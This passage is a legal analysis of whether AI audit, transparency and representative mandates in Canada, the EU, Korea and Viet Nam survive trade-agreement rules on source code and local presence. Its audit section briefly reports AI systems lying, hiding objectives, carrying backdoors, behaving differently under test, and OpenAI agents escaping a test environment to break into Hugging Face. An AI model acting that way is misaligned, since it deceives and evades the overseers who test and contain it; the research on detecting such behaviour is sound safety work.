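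The text supports the claim about regulatory space, especially for source code. The claim about data protection is oversimplified, because "based on" hides the fact that a sentence was omitted and a condition on transfers was added. Ruiz Diaz also complains that the Commission has asserted, without publishing a detailed analysis, that the agreement is consistent with the Digital Markets Act and allows regulators the access they need. His request that the Commission release its internal assessments is sensible, since an explanation of Article 11(3) would answer several of his objections.

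A good defence may also be of little use if officials weaken a rule to avoid a dispute. Domínguez de Olazábal cites a report that EU legislators narrowed regulators' access to source code in the AI Act after the Commission's trade department warned of a conflict with trade commitments. This is the best evidence for the critics' fear that trade rules discourage regulation. The legislators settled the AI Act before the Singapore talks ended in July 2024, so the warning cannot have been based on that agreement's final text. Existing agreements with Japan and the UK gave regulators less access to code.

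Ruiz Diaz argues that the EU could fully protect its freedom to regulate only by removing these provisions from dispute settlement. RCEP does this for its whole e-commerce chapter. But the EU could then not enforce the same provisions if Singapore imposed unfair demands on European companies.

### The agreements with Korea and Canada

The EU and South Korea signed a digital trade agreement in June 2026 (Denselow, 2026, *South Korea and European Union sign digital trade agreement*). The agreement did not take effect on signing, and as of early December there was no known confirmation that it had since done so.

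Its wording is close to the Singapore text. The EDPS's *Opinion 27/2025* (2025) finds the same clause on the right to regulate and a personal-data safeguard with the same condition about general transfer instruments. The basic ban on demanding source code is almost word for word the same, and the examples of legitimate aims for obtaining it again omit data protection.

The Korean text differs mainly on data transfers. Like the revised Japan agreement, it bars governments from requiring their approval before a transfer. A footnote still allows them to require approval to protect personal data, so the EU's privacy rules should be safe. But the permit rule for carmakers' sensor data would need an exception if the data contained nothing personal. Disputes over personal data are less likely with Korea than with Singapore, because the Commission has already decided that Korean law protects such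 data adequately.

Canada concluded negotiations with the EU on 30 October 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026). If the final text follows the Singapore model, Canadian inspectors could demand source code from a European AI developer without having to prove necessity. The USMCA's narrower wording would still apply if they made the same demand of an American developer.

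## Could a mandatory audit of source code and models be defended?

Suppose Canada passes a law on high-risk AI systems, defined as those that screen job applicants or advise patients. Each system must pass an audit before sale and every year afterwards. The regulator may do the audit itself or appoint a private auditor, who may demand the system's source code and model weights "where needed". A developer that refuses must stop selling in Canada. Two American companies object. One sells a program that ranks job applicants, and the other sells a chatbot, built on a large language model, that advises patients about their symptoms. The United States complains under the USMCA.

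The source-code rule does not affect tests, records or penalties, so the dispute would be only about the auditor's right to demand code and weights.

### Are model weights source code or an algorithm?

The ranking program's code is plainly source code. The chatbot's weights are harder to classify, and each side has a serious argument.

The United States would start with the treaty's definition of an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps" (International Trade Administration, *Digital Trade*, 2023). A trained model answers a question through a long sequence of multiplications and additions, and the weights supply the numbers for those steps. *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that computer scientists have no settled definition of source code. People often call machine-learning models "code" too, because a computer can execute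 them. The United States could also cite the rule's purpose, which USTR's *The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement Fact Sheet* describes as protecting proprietary code and algorithms against "forced disclosure". A developer's weights are often a more valuable secret than the program that runs them.

Canada would answer that the treaty protects an algorithm only if it is "expressed in that source code". Programmers write source code, but weights come from training, and developers usually store them in a separate file. The chatbot's code tells the computer to multiply by the numbers in that file but does not contain them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also separates the two, listing weights among a model's internals and source code in another category with training data and documentation. Draft EU rules on evaluating AI models named source code and model weights as separate items, according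 to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

Canada has the better argument for large models, because the American reading gives too little effect to the words "expressed in that source code". The answer could differ for a simple system, such as a ranking program that adds 0.4 points for each year of experience and 0.3 for each correct test answer. If those weights are typed into the program, they are part of its source code, so the treaty protects them.

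If the rule does not cover the chatbot's weights, Canada can demand them without an exception, as long as it breaches no other duty. But a panel might find that the rule does cover weights, so Canada should be ready to justify demands for weights as well as code.

### Is access a condition of sale?

The pre-sale audit clearly makes access to code a condition of selling, which the source-code rule forbids. Canada could point out that auditors ask for code only when they need it, so most developers may never face a demand. That point would not help against a company that was asked for its code and had to comply or leave the market.

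Canada has a slightly stronger argument about the yearly audits, because the product is already on sale when they happen. But under this law, a developer that refuses an audit must stop selling, so access is a condition of continuing to sell. If the only penalty were a moderate fine, Canada could argue that the company remained free to sell. The United States would reply that a legal duty on every seller is a condition whatever the penalty, and a panel would probably agree if the fine were large enough to drive companies out of the market.

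### Is a scheduled audit a "specific" inspection?

The USMCA lets regulators require source code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination" or legal proceeding. The United States would argue that "specific" has no meaning if it covers every regularly scheduled audit. Some American critics of the treaty also read this exception narrowly. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Schakowsky (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky wrote that the agreement bars governments from requiring source code "outside of open investigations". *Trade Pacts Should Not Have Special Secrecy Guarantees for Source Code* (Rangel and Wallach, 2024) describes an extremely narrow exception for specific investigations, enforcement actions and judicial proceedings. Both accounts omit "inspection" and "examination", the words Canada needs to defend a mandatory audit.

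Canada would argue that "specific" requires an identified inspection, not a suspicion of wrongdoing. The yearly check of a lift in a particular building is a specific inspection, even though the law requires one for every lift. If regulators could obtain code only after they suspected a breach, "inspection" and "examination" would add little to "investigation". Canada's official statement on implementing the agreement, published by Global Affairs Canada, repeats the treaty's phrase without explaining it, so it does not settle the point.

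Later agreements omit the disputed word. The digital trade agreement between the United Kingdom and Ukraine, which Jones and colleagues quote, lets regulators obtain code "in furtherance of" an investigation, inspection or examination. The United States could cite this as evidence that negotiators who want to permit routine audits can write that into the text. This evidence would carry limited weight because other governments wrote the agreement several years later.

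The defence would probably depend on how the auditor makes the demand. A written request to one company about one product and one unanswered question fits the allowance well, but a standing order for every developer to upload its code each January does not. Canada's law permits both, because its only condition is "where needed".

Using private auditors creates another difficulty, because the allowance mentions only "the regulatory body". A contractor who examines the code in the regulator's office, under its direction, could plausibly count as part of that body, but it would be much harder to include an outside firm that takes the code away. Jones and colleagues recommend that future agreements cover assessments "by or on behalf of" a regulator.

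In this scenario, a private auditor demands the ranking program's code and a copy of the chatbot's weights during routine yearly audits. If the panel accepts the American position on weights and finds that both demands breach the source-code rule, Canada would need to rely on the general exceptions.

### What Canada would have to justify

Canada would need a different ground for each product. It could defend the audit of the ranking program as a way to enforce its ban on discrimination in hiring, and the audit of the chatbot as a way to protect health. Jones and colleagues quote experts who advise regulators to demand code only in exceptional cases involving a high risk to public morals, public order, or life and health. These experts leave out the enforcement of another law, the ground that best suits the hiring audit, but they are right to emphasize high risk.

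A panel would accept that preventing discrimination and protecting patients are important aims, but it would focus more on what the disputed power adds. In the seal products case, the Appellate Body confirmed that a respondent must justify the aspects of its measure that caused the breach. Canada would therefore have to show that access to code or weights lets auditors achieve something they otherwise could not, and not just that audits prevent harm.

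Policy Options says that a decision can be audited only if the developer discloses the model's weights, and that otherwise people have to take the developer's word for it. Recent research is more mixed.

### What auditors can establish at each level of access

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a system and study its outputs. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability that a model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access covers the weights and all the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Auditing researchers call access to source code, training data and internal documents "outside-the-box" access.

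Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what some of these levels add. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how much of a system each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and the auditor's size. The results differed quite a bit across the three tasks they tested.

In the first task, the auditor estimated how far a system's average predictions differed between two groups of people. The researchers used 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two categories. Seeing the classifiers' internals reduced the average error by only one to three percentage points. For all but the smallest auditors, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by four to ten points. This makes sense because an auditor can measure the gap from outputs alone if it collects enough of them.

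The second task was to catch a dishonest developer who passed off a classifier's answer to one query as its answer to another. On a scale where 1 means perfect detection, an auditor that saw only the final predictions scored 0.50, no better than chance, however many queries it made. Access to the classifier's raw scores and all its internal layers raised the auditor's score to roughly 0.69 on average.

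In the third task, auditors had to tell whether a language model was lying, across four models with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. With 3,000 transcripts but no view of the internals, auditors scored 0.90. With activations from a single layer, they scored 0.92 after only 100 transcripts and 0.98 after 3,000. Deeper layers added almost nothing for most of the models. But the average score of auditors with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not trained on, and for some kinds of lies more access made the results worse.

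These experiments support giving auditors access to activations for some purposes. They did not test access to weights or source code, and two of the three used classifiers far simpler than a commercial product. Their results also show only the minimum an auditor can do at each level of access, since a better method might achieve more.

The best evidence for deeper access comes from an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. As Goyal and colleagues summarise it, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered an objective hidden in the model, while a team that could only query it did not. Because the successful team had both weights and data, the game does not show which mattered. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* also reports that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers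 that change a model's behaviour.

None of this research measures what source code adds. Canada could still argue that code matters because it may contain a rule that discards some applicants before the model scores them, or an instruction to behave differently during a test. The engine software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. But researchers first exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road, so the United States could cite the same case against Canada.

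### Alternatives for the ranking program

The United States could propose that auditors submit thousands of invented job applications, matched except for sex or apparent ethnicity, through an ordinary employer's account. The developer would not know which applications came from the auditor, so it would struggle to substitute false answers. The experiment on dishonest developers suggests that auditors need internal access, but this test would remove much of that need.

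Auditors could also obtain records of the program's past decisions, but the records must be detailed enough. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two systems, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. They found that anonymising the data or cutting it to a minimum could greatly increase errors, even in simple comparisons between groups. An alternative that gave Canada only a heavily anonymised sample might therefore not achieve Canada's chosen level of protection.

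The regulator could get some of the evidence from the Canadian employers who use the program. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that a business using someone else's model typically holds the logs, the instructions given to the model and records of its actions, but not the weights. These records are especially useful once the program has been sold, when users may notice problems that never appeared in controlled tests.

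With test applications and full records, the regulator could measure discrimination as well as it could with the code. It could then order the developer to correct the program, so Canada would probably fail to show that it needed the code for a routine audit.

A demand for source code would be easier to defend if the tests found something that the regulator could not explain from the records or the developer's answers. Suppose the program rejects women over fifty much more often than equally qualified men, and two attempted repairs make no difference. A regulator that then asks for the relevant part of the code has a specific reason, and the milder methods have already failed.

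### Alternatives for the chatbot

Canada would have a stronger case for looking inside the chatbot. Suppose Canada fears it recommends a sponsor's medicine when a patient uses certain words. Auditors could ask a million ordinary questions without using those words. The auditing game and the research on backdoors would help Canada show that internal access can reveal behaviour that questioning alone misses.

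An auditor can look inside a model without taking a copy. The United States could propose a supervised inspection in which the auditor chooses the tests, the developer runs them on its own computers, and the auditor sees the activations but doesn't copy the weights. If the treaty protects weights, the auditor would still have access to protected material, but this would restrict trade less than making the developer hand over a copy.

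The value of a supervised inspection depends on who sets its terms. In 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three outside researchers then spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. Canada could reasonably reject an alternative on those terms. Rejecting one would be harder if Canadian law let the auditor choose the questions, run any relevant test and report freely to the regulator.

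Canada would probably lose if it insisted on a copy of the weights, because supervised inspection would be a workable alternative. China's defence of its import rules failed for a similar reason, since state content review was a workable alternative to them. Canada should be able to keep the power to inspect the weights under supervision if it could show why questioning the chatbot was not enough.

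### How the EU AI Act limits access to code

The EU's AI Act has already turned this comparison of alternatives into a procedure. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the national authorities that check high-risk AI systems get full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data, where relevant and limited to what they need. Article 74(13) lets them obtain source code only after a reasoned request, and only if two conditions are met:

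- they need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems;
- they have exhausted testing, auditing and checks based on the developer's data and documents, or those methods have "proved insufficient".

The first condition connects the code to a particular legal requirement, which helps a government explain what access contributes. The second makes officials try less restrictive methods first, so by the time a trading partner complained, the authority should have a record of which tests it had run and why they were insufficient. A panel would still judge necessity for itself, and the wording would do little to help an authority that had declared every test insufficient after cursory testing.

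Article 74(13) does not mention weights, but the Act as adopted in 2024 covered them in an annex on assessments before sale. An outside assessment body, where one is involved, may see a trained model and its relevant parameters after a reasoned request, but only once all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. Canada could likewise require that other means be tried before access is given to either code or weights.

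Article 92 takes a different approach to general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the EU's AI Office can evaluate such a model when the information it has requested is insufficient, or when a scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. The Office may appoint independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* says it may also request access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons and set a deadline, according to the text on activeMind.legal.

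These steps make an Article 92 evaluation seem closer to a "specific" investigation than Canada's yearly audit. But Article 92 does not require that testing through an interface fail before the Commission asks for code. To defend a request under a necessity test, the Commission would have to explain from the facts of the case why it asked for code, whereas an authority acting under Article 74(13) should already have done so.

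### Equal treatment, foreign auditors and trade secrets

Even a necessary power to demand code must satisfy the chapeau. Canada's law covers domestic and foreign systems alike, which helps, but a panel would also look at how auditors use the power. If they demanded code in thirty of sixty audits of American systems but in two of forty audits of Canadian ones, Canada would need to show that the American systems posed greater risks or had failed more of the earlier tests.

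Canada would also have to consider audits done abroad. If an American laboratory had run the same tests on the same version of the chatbot, a second full audit in Canada would be hard to justify. Canada need not accept every foreign certificate, but it should let foreign laboratories prove that they meet its standard. A rule that accepted only auditors based in Canada might also breach Canada's obligations on trade in services.

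Audits could also put trade secrets at risk, because a private auditor might advise a Canadian competitor of the company it was inspecting. If Canada allowed that, the United States could argue that the audits were a way to pass American technology to local firms. Rangel and Wallach point out that WTO rules already oblige governments to protect confidential business information, including source code and undisclosed algorithms. Canada could bar auditors from working for competitors for several years, record every file they open and punish leaks. These safeguards would also help Canada meet the condition on unauthorised disclosure in the USMCA's own allowance.

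### The likely result under each agreement

As the law stands, Canada would probably lose over the routine demand for the ranking program's code and, if weights are protected, over the demand for a copy of the chatbot's weights. It could keep the audits. A revised law that followed the order in Article 74(13) would have a good chance of surviving, partly because many of its requests would fall within the USMCA's allowance for specific inspections and so need no exception.

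The table shows how the revised law's demands for source code would probably fare under other treaty texts.

| Agreement | Main defence for the auditor's request | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| USMCA | Allowance for a specific inspection, then the general exceptions | Probably defensible if the regulator receives the code |
| CPTPP | General exceptions, unless the software is not mass-market or runs critical infrastructure | Less certain, because Canada would have to prove necessity |
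| EU–Singapore | Clause allowing inspections before or after sale, including by bodies with delegated powers | Strong, with no full necessity test |
| EU–Japan | Mainly the general exceptions | Similar to the CPTPP |

If Japan challenged the same audit of a mass-market program under the CPTPP, Canada would depend much more on proof that testing had failed, because the CPTPP gives regulators no express right to see code. Under the Singapore text, even the original law would have a fair chance of surviving a challenge, provided the auditors had delegated powers, enforced a law with a legitimate aim and kept the code confidential.

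### A stronger version of the audit law

Canada could replace "where needed" with a fixed order of steps:

1. The auditor tests the system through an ordinary customer's account.
2. If the results leave a stated question open, the regulator obtains documents, logs and data detailed enough to answer it.
3. If the question remains open, the auditor inspects the model's internals on the developer's computers, using tests that the auditor chooses.
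4. The regulator may demand source code only if the earlier steps have failed, and only the parts that bear on the question. It may demand a copy of the weights only if supervised inspection has also failed.

The law should let the regulator skip a step in an emergency, for example if the chatbot is giving dangerous advice and the developer is deleting its logs. Each request should name the product, the suspected fault or unanswered question, and the legal requirement at stake. The regulator itself should receive any code. If it needs outside experts, they should work under its direction in a secure room.

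A developer should be able to ask an independent official to review a request quickly, before handing anything over. If the developer still refuses during a yearly audit, the regulator could start with a fine and ban sales only where it has no other way to establish that the product is safe or lawful. This would strengthen the argument that access after sale is not a condition of selling.

The regulator should also record what it learns at each step. If supervised inspections repeatedly find dangerous faults that earlier tests missed, Canada will have evidence that is missing from current research. If the regulator requests source code for five years and finds nothing new, parliament should remove its power to make those requests before another government challenges it.

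## Could transparency duties be defended?

Audit mandates conflict with the source-code rule because auditors may want to look inside an AI system. Most transparency mandates require less, such as labelling AI output, describing how a model was built or telling officials whom to contact, and most of these requirements breach no treaty duty. The legal risk is lowest for labels on AI-generated content, higher for public summaries of training data and higher still for technical documents for regulators. It is highest for the requirement to name a representative in the country, although that requirement sounds trivial.

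| Duty | Most plausible breach | Exception that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI-generated content | Unequal treatment of foreign services or products | Enforcing laws against deception |
| Public summary of training data | Unequal treatment | Enforcing copyright or privacy law |
| Technical documents for a regulator | Source-code rule, if the documents must contain code or a full algorithm | The source-code rule's own limits, then health or the enforcement of a safety law |
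| Local representative | Local presence rule | Enforcing the other duties in the AI law |

### Which duties apply at the end of 2026

An American company that runs a text and image generator from California, with no office in Europe or Asia, must still comply in the EU with Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 50 requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, gave generators already on the market until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), and that grace period has just ended.

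The Omnibus postponed the duties on high-risk systems, including technical documentation, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It left in place Articles 53 and 54, which cover general-purpose models. Those articles have applied since August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on sale by then into compliance.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, companies must tell users in advance when a product uses generative or "high-impact" AI, and may have to label realistic images, video and audio. Some foreign companies must also appoint a domestic representative. The responsible ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm. The delay might not prevent a trade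 complaint, since the panel on Mexico's corn decree ruled against an order that Mexico had not yet carried out.

Viet Nam, a CPTPP party, has had an AI law in force since 1 March 2026. The government's translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), includes versions of three of the duties: labels, technical documents and a local contact or representative. Systems already in operation have 12 to 18 months to comply, depending on the field, according to LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025).

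### Labels on AI-generated content

Neither a notice that a picture is AI-generated nor an invisible mark in the image file reveals source code. The developer may have to change its program to add the mark, but the source-code rule does not forbid that. Demanding the marking program itself to check how easily someone could remove the mark would be a problem, but a regulator could usually find out by testing marked files.

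The National Foreign Trade Council, an American business association, objected to Korea's rules in a filing to the US Trade Representative, arguing that public disclosures and labels risk exposing commercially sensitive information (NFTC 2025). The worry is reasonable for some disclosures, but a competitor learns from a label only that the company used AI.

A labelling rule is more likely to breach the duties on equal treatment. If Korea accepted only a watermark that a Korean company had patented, or required labels only on foreign songs, the United States would have a serious claim. Korea could then rely on paragraph (c) of GATS Article XIV, which names the prevention of deceptive practices. This defence suits a label on a realistic video of a doctor recommending a medicine. It is weaker for marks on all AI-written text, because most product descriptions deceive nobody, whether a person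 or an AI wrote them. Viet Nam requires machine-readable marks on audio, images and video but not on text, so a complainant could propose that narrower rule as an alternative to the EU's.

In comments on Korea's draft enforcement decree, the industry group CCIA (2025) suggested other alternatives. It asked the government to accept labels that comply with comparable foreign laws and to let one clear mark satisfy overlapping duties. Korea would struggle to reject either proposal if the foreign label informed users equally well. CCIA also wanted the duty to fall only on businesses that deploy AI, not on those that develop it. That would protect people less, because someone who wants to deceive them will not add a label, while a mark that the generator adds automatically is already in the file.

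### Summaries of training data

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. A summary that names the main collections of books, websites and images does not disclose source code or a sequence of steps. Ruiz Diaz argues that the source-code rule in the EU's agreement with Singapore protects training data, but even on that reading, a provider that publishes a summary does not hand over the data.

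The California company's better complaint would be about trade secrets, which WTO rules on intellectual property require governments to protect. This complaint becomes stronger as the summary becomes more detailed. The GATS exceptions would not help the EU against it, because they apply only to breaches of the services agreement.

If a panel found that the duty put foreign AI services at a disadvantage, the EU would argue that the summary helps to enforce copyright. Paragraph (c) does not mention copyright, although the matching paragraph in the GATT does. A complainant could call the omission deliberate, since the drafters of the GATS had the GATT list to work from. The EU has the better argument, because the laws named in paragraph (c) are only examples.

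The EU would find it harder to identify which copyright duty the summary enforces. If the company copied the books in California, American law governs the copying. The EU would therefore rely on Article 53(1)(c), which requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and for respecting authors who have opted out. According to the Act's preamble, this duty applies wherever the training took place. A complainant would object that the EU was applying its copyright law abroad, and the EU would answer that it was setting a condition for selling models in Europe. A panel would probably accept the EU's answer, but no WTO ruling settles the point.

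The summary helps copyright enforcement, but only to a limited extent. In *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, Kochetkov (2026) observes that rightsholders cannot inspect a training collection, so the summary is their only routine source of information. He also finds that the duty suits regulators better than the people who would act on the information. For example, a novelist may learn that a model was trained on a certain library of books but not whether the library included hers.

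The United States could propose that companies answer authors' questions privately instead of publishing anything. But authors would have to know which of many developers to ask, and answering thousands of individual requests could cost a company more than publishing one summary. The EU could therefore probably show that the summary is necessary. It could also choose a ground for its defence more easily if the summary helped people find out whether a model had used their personal data, because privacy is listed in paragraph (c).

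### Technical documents for regulators

Under Article 53(1)(a), providers must keep technical documents and give them to the EU's AI Office on request. The documents must include the model's architecture, its number of parameters (which does not reveal their values), the training method, the main design choices, the origin of the data and the computing power used. None of this requires disclosing source code, so the duty probably does not breach any source-code rule.

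The USMCA would leave less room for such a duty because it also protects algorithms expressed in source code, and documents that set out every step and weighting could count as such an algorithm. Requesting extracts of code to illustrate the documents would breach the rule unless one of the rule's own limits applied.

Viet Nam's law avoids most of this difficulty. Providers of high-risk systems must explain the systems' purpose and operating principles "at functional description level", along with the main types of input data and the controls on risk. These explanations need not disclose "source code, detailed algorithms, parameter sets" or business secrets. Other governments could copy this clause with little downside, and keep a separate power to request code for a particular investigation.

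Who receives the information matters as well as what it contains. Korea's draft decree required companies with high-impact systems to post the main points of their risk management on their websites. CCIA proposed that officials review the documents confidentially instead. If Korea's only aim was to check compliance, this would be a good alternative. If it also wanted patients to compare two diagnostic systems before choosing one, confidential review would not allow that, though a short public summary might.

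If a documentation duty requires disclosure of protected code, a government can defend it on the same grounds as an audit. It can rely first on the agreement's allowance for inspections, if there is one, and then on the general exceptions for health or the enforcement of another law.

### Does a representative count as an office?

The local presence rule in the CPTPP and the USMCA bars governments from requiring a local office, meaning "a representative office or any form of enterprise". KORUS, the trade agreement between Korea and the United States, has the same rule.

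Korea would argue that appointing a representative is different from opening an office, because the California company could hire a law firm in Seoul and establish nothing itself. The United States would reply that the representative amounts to a Korean office, because it must have an address in Korea and deal with the ministry on the company's behalf. The United States could add that the law treats the representative's violations as the company's own, according to a legal guide from Chambers.

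Korea has the better reading as long as an independent agent satisfies its requirement. Its argument would be weaker if the law required a subsidiary or permanent staff. Viet Nam's law comes closer to requiring these. Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a legal contact point in the country, and those whose systems need mandatory certification must have "a commercial presence or an authorized representative". The option of appointing a representative protects Viet Nam, because a rule that accepted only a commercial presence would plainly breach the CPTPP unless Viet Nam had reserved the right to adopt it.

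The treaty rule also applies only if appointing a representative is a condition of supplying the service. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* reports that Korea's maximum fine for failing to appoint one is KRW 30 million, or about $20,000. Korea could argue that the appointment is not a condition because a company can still sell after paying the fine, though a panel might treat any legal duty on a seller as a condition.

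The EU could not make that argument, because Article 54 requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative before they put a model on the market. But the United States has no trade agreement with the EU that bans local presence requirements, so it would have to claim unequal treatment under the GATS. The EU's agreement with the United Kingdom bans requirements to set up an enterprise or be resident, but it does not mention representative offices. A British complaint about Article 54 would therefore be harder to win than an American complaint about a similar Korean duty.

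### What American industry and officials have said

NFTC told the Trade Representative that Korea's duty "could act as a disguised local presence mandate". It also said that a separate Korean proposal to make large online platforms appoint a local agent could violate market access commitments in KORUS. The market access claim is weaker than the local presence claim, because those commitments concern limits on the number of suppliers and their legal form, and appointing an agent affects neither.

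In CCIA's *Korea Digital Trade Multi-association Letter to Sec. Lutnick* (2025), five American associations, including NFTC, asked the commerce secretary to seek a delay to the whole Act. CCIA did not object to the representative in its ten pages of comments on the draft decree.

The US government's public statements have been milder. In its guide to the Act, the Commerce Department tells exporters to check whether they need a representative and does not call the duty a trade barrier. In March 2026 the Trade Representative said that Korea had committed not to discriminate against American companies in its laws on digital services, according to Asia Business Daily's *USTR*. Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* reported that the agency had added complaints about AI procurement and security certification to its annual list of trade barriers.

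A complaint would also be awkward because the United States itself requires foreign makers of medicines and medical devices to name a US agent before selling there. This requirement does not breach the local presence rule, which covers services, but it would help Korea argue that governments do not ordinarily regard an agent as an office.

### Defending the representative

If a panel agreed with the United States that Korea's duty to appoint a representative breaches KORUS, Korea could invoke GATS Article XIV, which KORUS incorporates for trade in services. It could argue that the representative helps to enforce its AI law.

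As in the Argentine case, Korea would have to name specific obligations that are consistent with the agreement, such as the duty to label realistic AI-generated video. These obligations could probably be in the same act as the duty to appoint a representative. A panel would also accept that preventing deception and protecting people from unsafe systems are important aims.

The representative's **contribution** is less obvious. According to Chambers, it submits reports on safety measures, applies for official decisions on whether a system is high-impact, and supports the required safeguards. The requirement gives officials someone in Korea who must receive an order and answer for it. But a representative such as a Seoul law firm cannot repair a model in California, and the small fine gives a large company little reason to obey. Korea would need evidence that representatives change how companies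 behave. It has required some foreign online companies to appoint local agents for privacy matters since 2019, so it may have useful records. For example, the contribution would be clear if companies with agents had answered 38 of 40 official requests and companies without them had answered 25 of 40.

The **restriction on trade** is modest for a large company, which can hire a local firm. According to the International Trade Administration, a foreign company without a Korean address may need a representative if it meets any one of these thresholds:

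- total revenue of at least KRW 1 trillion ($662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least KRW 10 billion ($6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year.

IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* says these limits spare all but the largest global technology companies. This is fair for the total revenue threshold, but a start-up can earn $6.6 million from AI and still find a permanent agent expensive.

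The United States would then propose alternatives, such as an **electronic contact point**, an address that the company must monitor, with a deadline for replies. For a cooperative company, this would work as well as a representative and cost less. Korea would answer that it needs the representative for companies that do not reply. It could cite the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires foreign online services to have both an electronic contact point and a legal representative. That shows that another government sees a separate use for each, but not that Korea needs both.

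The United States could strengthen its proposal by having companies agree in advance that an electronic order is legally binding. Korea would then have to explain what is gained by having a law firm in Seoul as the company's representative. Its best answer would be that it can question or fine the representative if the company ignores the order, but this depends on Korean law making the representative personally responsible. If violations count only against the company abroad, the representative may do little more than receive documents, at considerable expense.

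Cooperation between regulators is a weaker alternative. The United States might offer to deliver Korean orders or help investigate American companies. After the gambling ruling, an offer to negotiate such help would not count as an alternative, so an existing agreement would have to cover this kind of case. Both countries belong to the Hague Service Convention, but it covers the delivery of legal papers abroad in civil and commercial matters and does not clearly extend to a ministry's orders. An American regulator would also struggle to enforce a Korean labelling duty that has no equivalent in American law.

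The alternative that is hardest for Korea to rebut comes from its own Act. A foreign company below the thresholds may have to appoint a representative if Korea has fined it for ignoring a suspension or correction order. The United States could propose using this trigger for every company, so that those that comply with orders would never need a representative. Korea would say that a company with millions of users can do great harm before it ignores a first order. That argument is persuasive for a medical chatbot but less so for a company whose only likely offence is a missing label.

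On this analysis, Korea could probably defend its rule for high-impact systems if it had figures like those above. It would be more likely to lose a dispute over a company whose AI only generates pictures, and which has accepted binding electronic orders and always answered on time. Korea could avoid much of this risk by letting such companies choose between a representative and an electronic contact point.

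### Size thresholds and exemptions

A threshold can discriminate even if it never mentions nationality. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* named two American companies as examples of those the Korean duty would cover. The duty applies only to companies without a Korean address, so every company that must appoint a representative is foreign. Korea could reply that foreign and domestic companies differ in a way directly relevant to enforcement, because its officials can already reach the domestic ones.

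Industry's main complaint is about Korea's computing-power threshold. Korea applies extra safety duties, including the submission of risk plans, to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations if they also meet other criteria. CCIA argues that this threshold covers American developers but not their Korean and Chinese competitors, and so may breach Korea's promises of equal treatment. It points to DeepSeek-V3, a capable Chinese model that falls below the threshold. On a standard estimate, DeepSeek trained it with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold.

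A panel would need more than a list of the companies affected, since American developers may cross the computing threshold simply because they train the largest models. CCIA's better argument is that computing power may be a poor measure of risk, which would make the threshold harder to justify. Korea could answer that a developer can count computing operations before release, while officials can learn what a model can do only by testing it. Korea's case would be much weaker if ministers had chosen the threshold to spare a Korean company.

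The EU's exemptions raise the opposite problem, because they favour small companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Omnibus simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized firms and for "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) notes that most EU companies are small or medium-sized and praises mid-caps for growth and innovation. A complainant would quote that language as evidence of industrial policy. The EU could answer that an American start-up with sixty employees can use the same short form, and that regulators still receive the information they need.

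Article 53 also exempts many open-source models from the duty to keep technical documents, unless they pose a systemic risk. This helps some European developers, but American and Chinese companies release open models too. The exemption is consistent with the goal of transparency because anyone can already inspect an open model. Open-source developers must still publish the training-data summary, which makes sense because a model's weights do not show which books it learned from.

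Exemptions for particular countries need the same kind of reason. Korea could excuse British companies from appointing a representative if British officials had agreed to deliver and enforce Korean orders, but not in return for lower tariffs on Korean cars.

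## Could frontier safety mandates be defended?

Frontier safety mandates regulate developers of the most capable AI models. The mildest require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Stricter laws require them to test their models and reduce the risks they find, and the strictest proposals would require licences for advanced AI or ban some of it. Publication and reporting duties probably breach no trade rule, but a ban may well breach one. To defend the ban, the government would have to show that it helps prevent a kind of disaster that has never happened.

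| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Threshold | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
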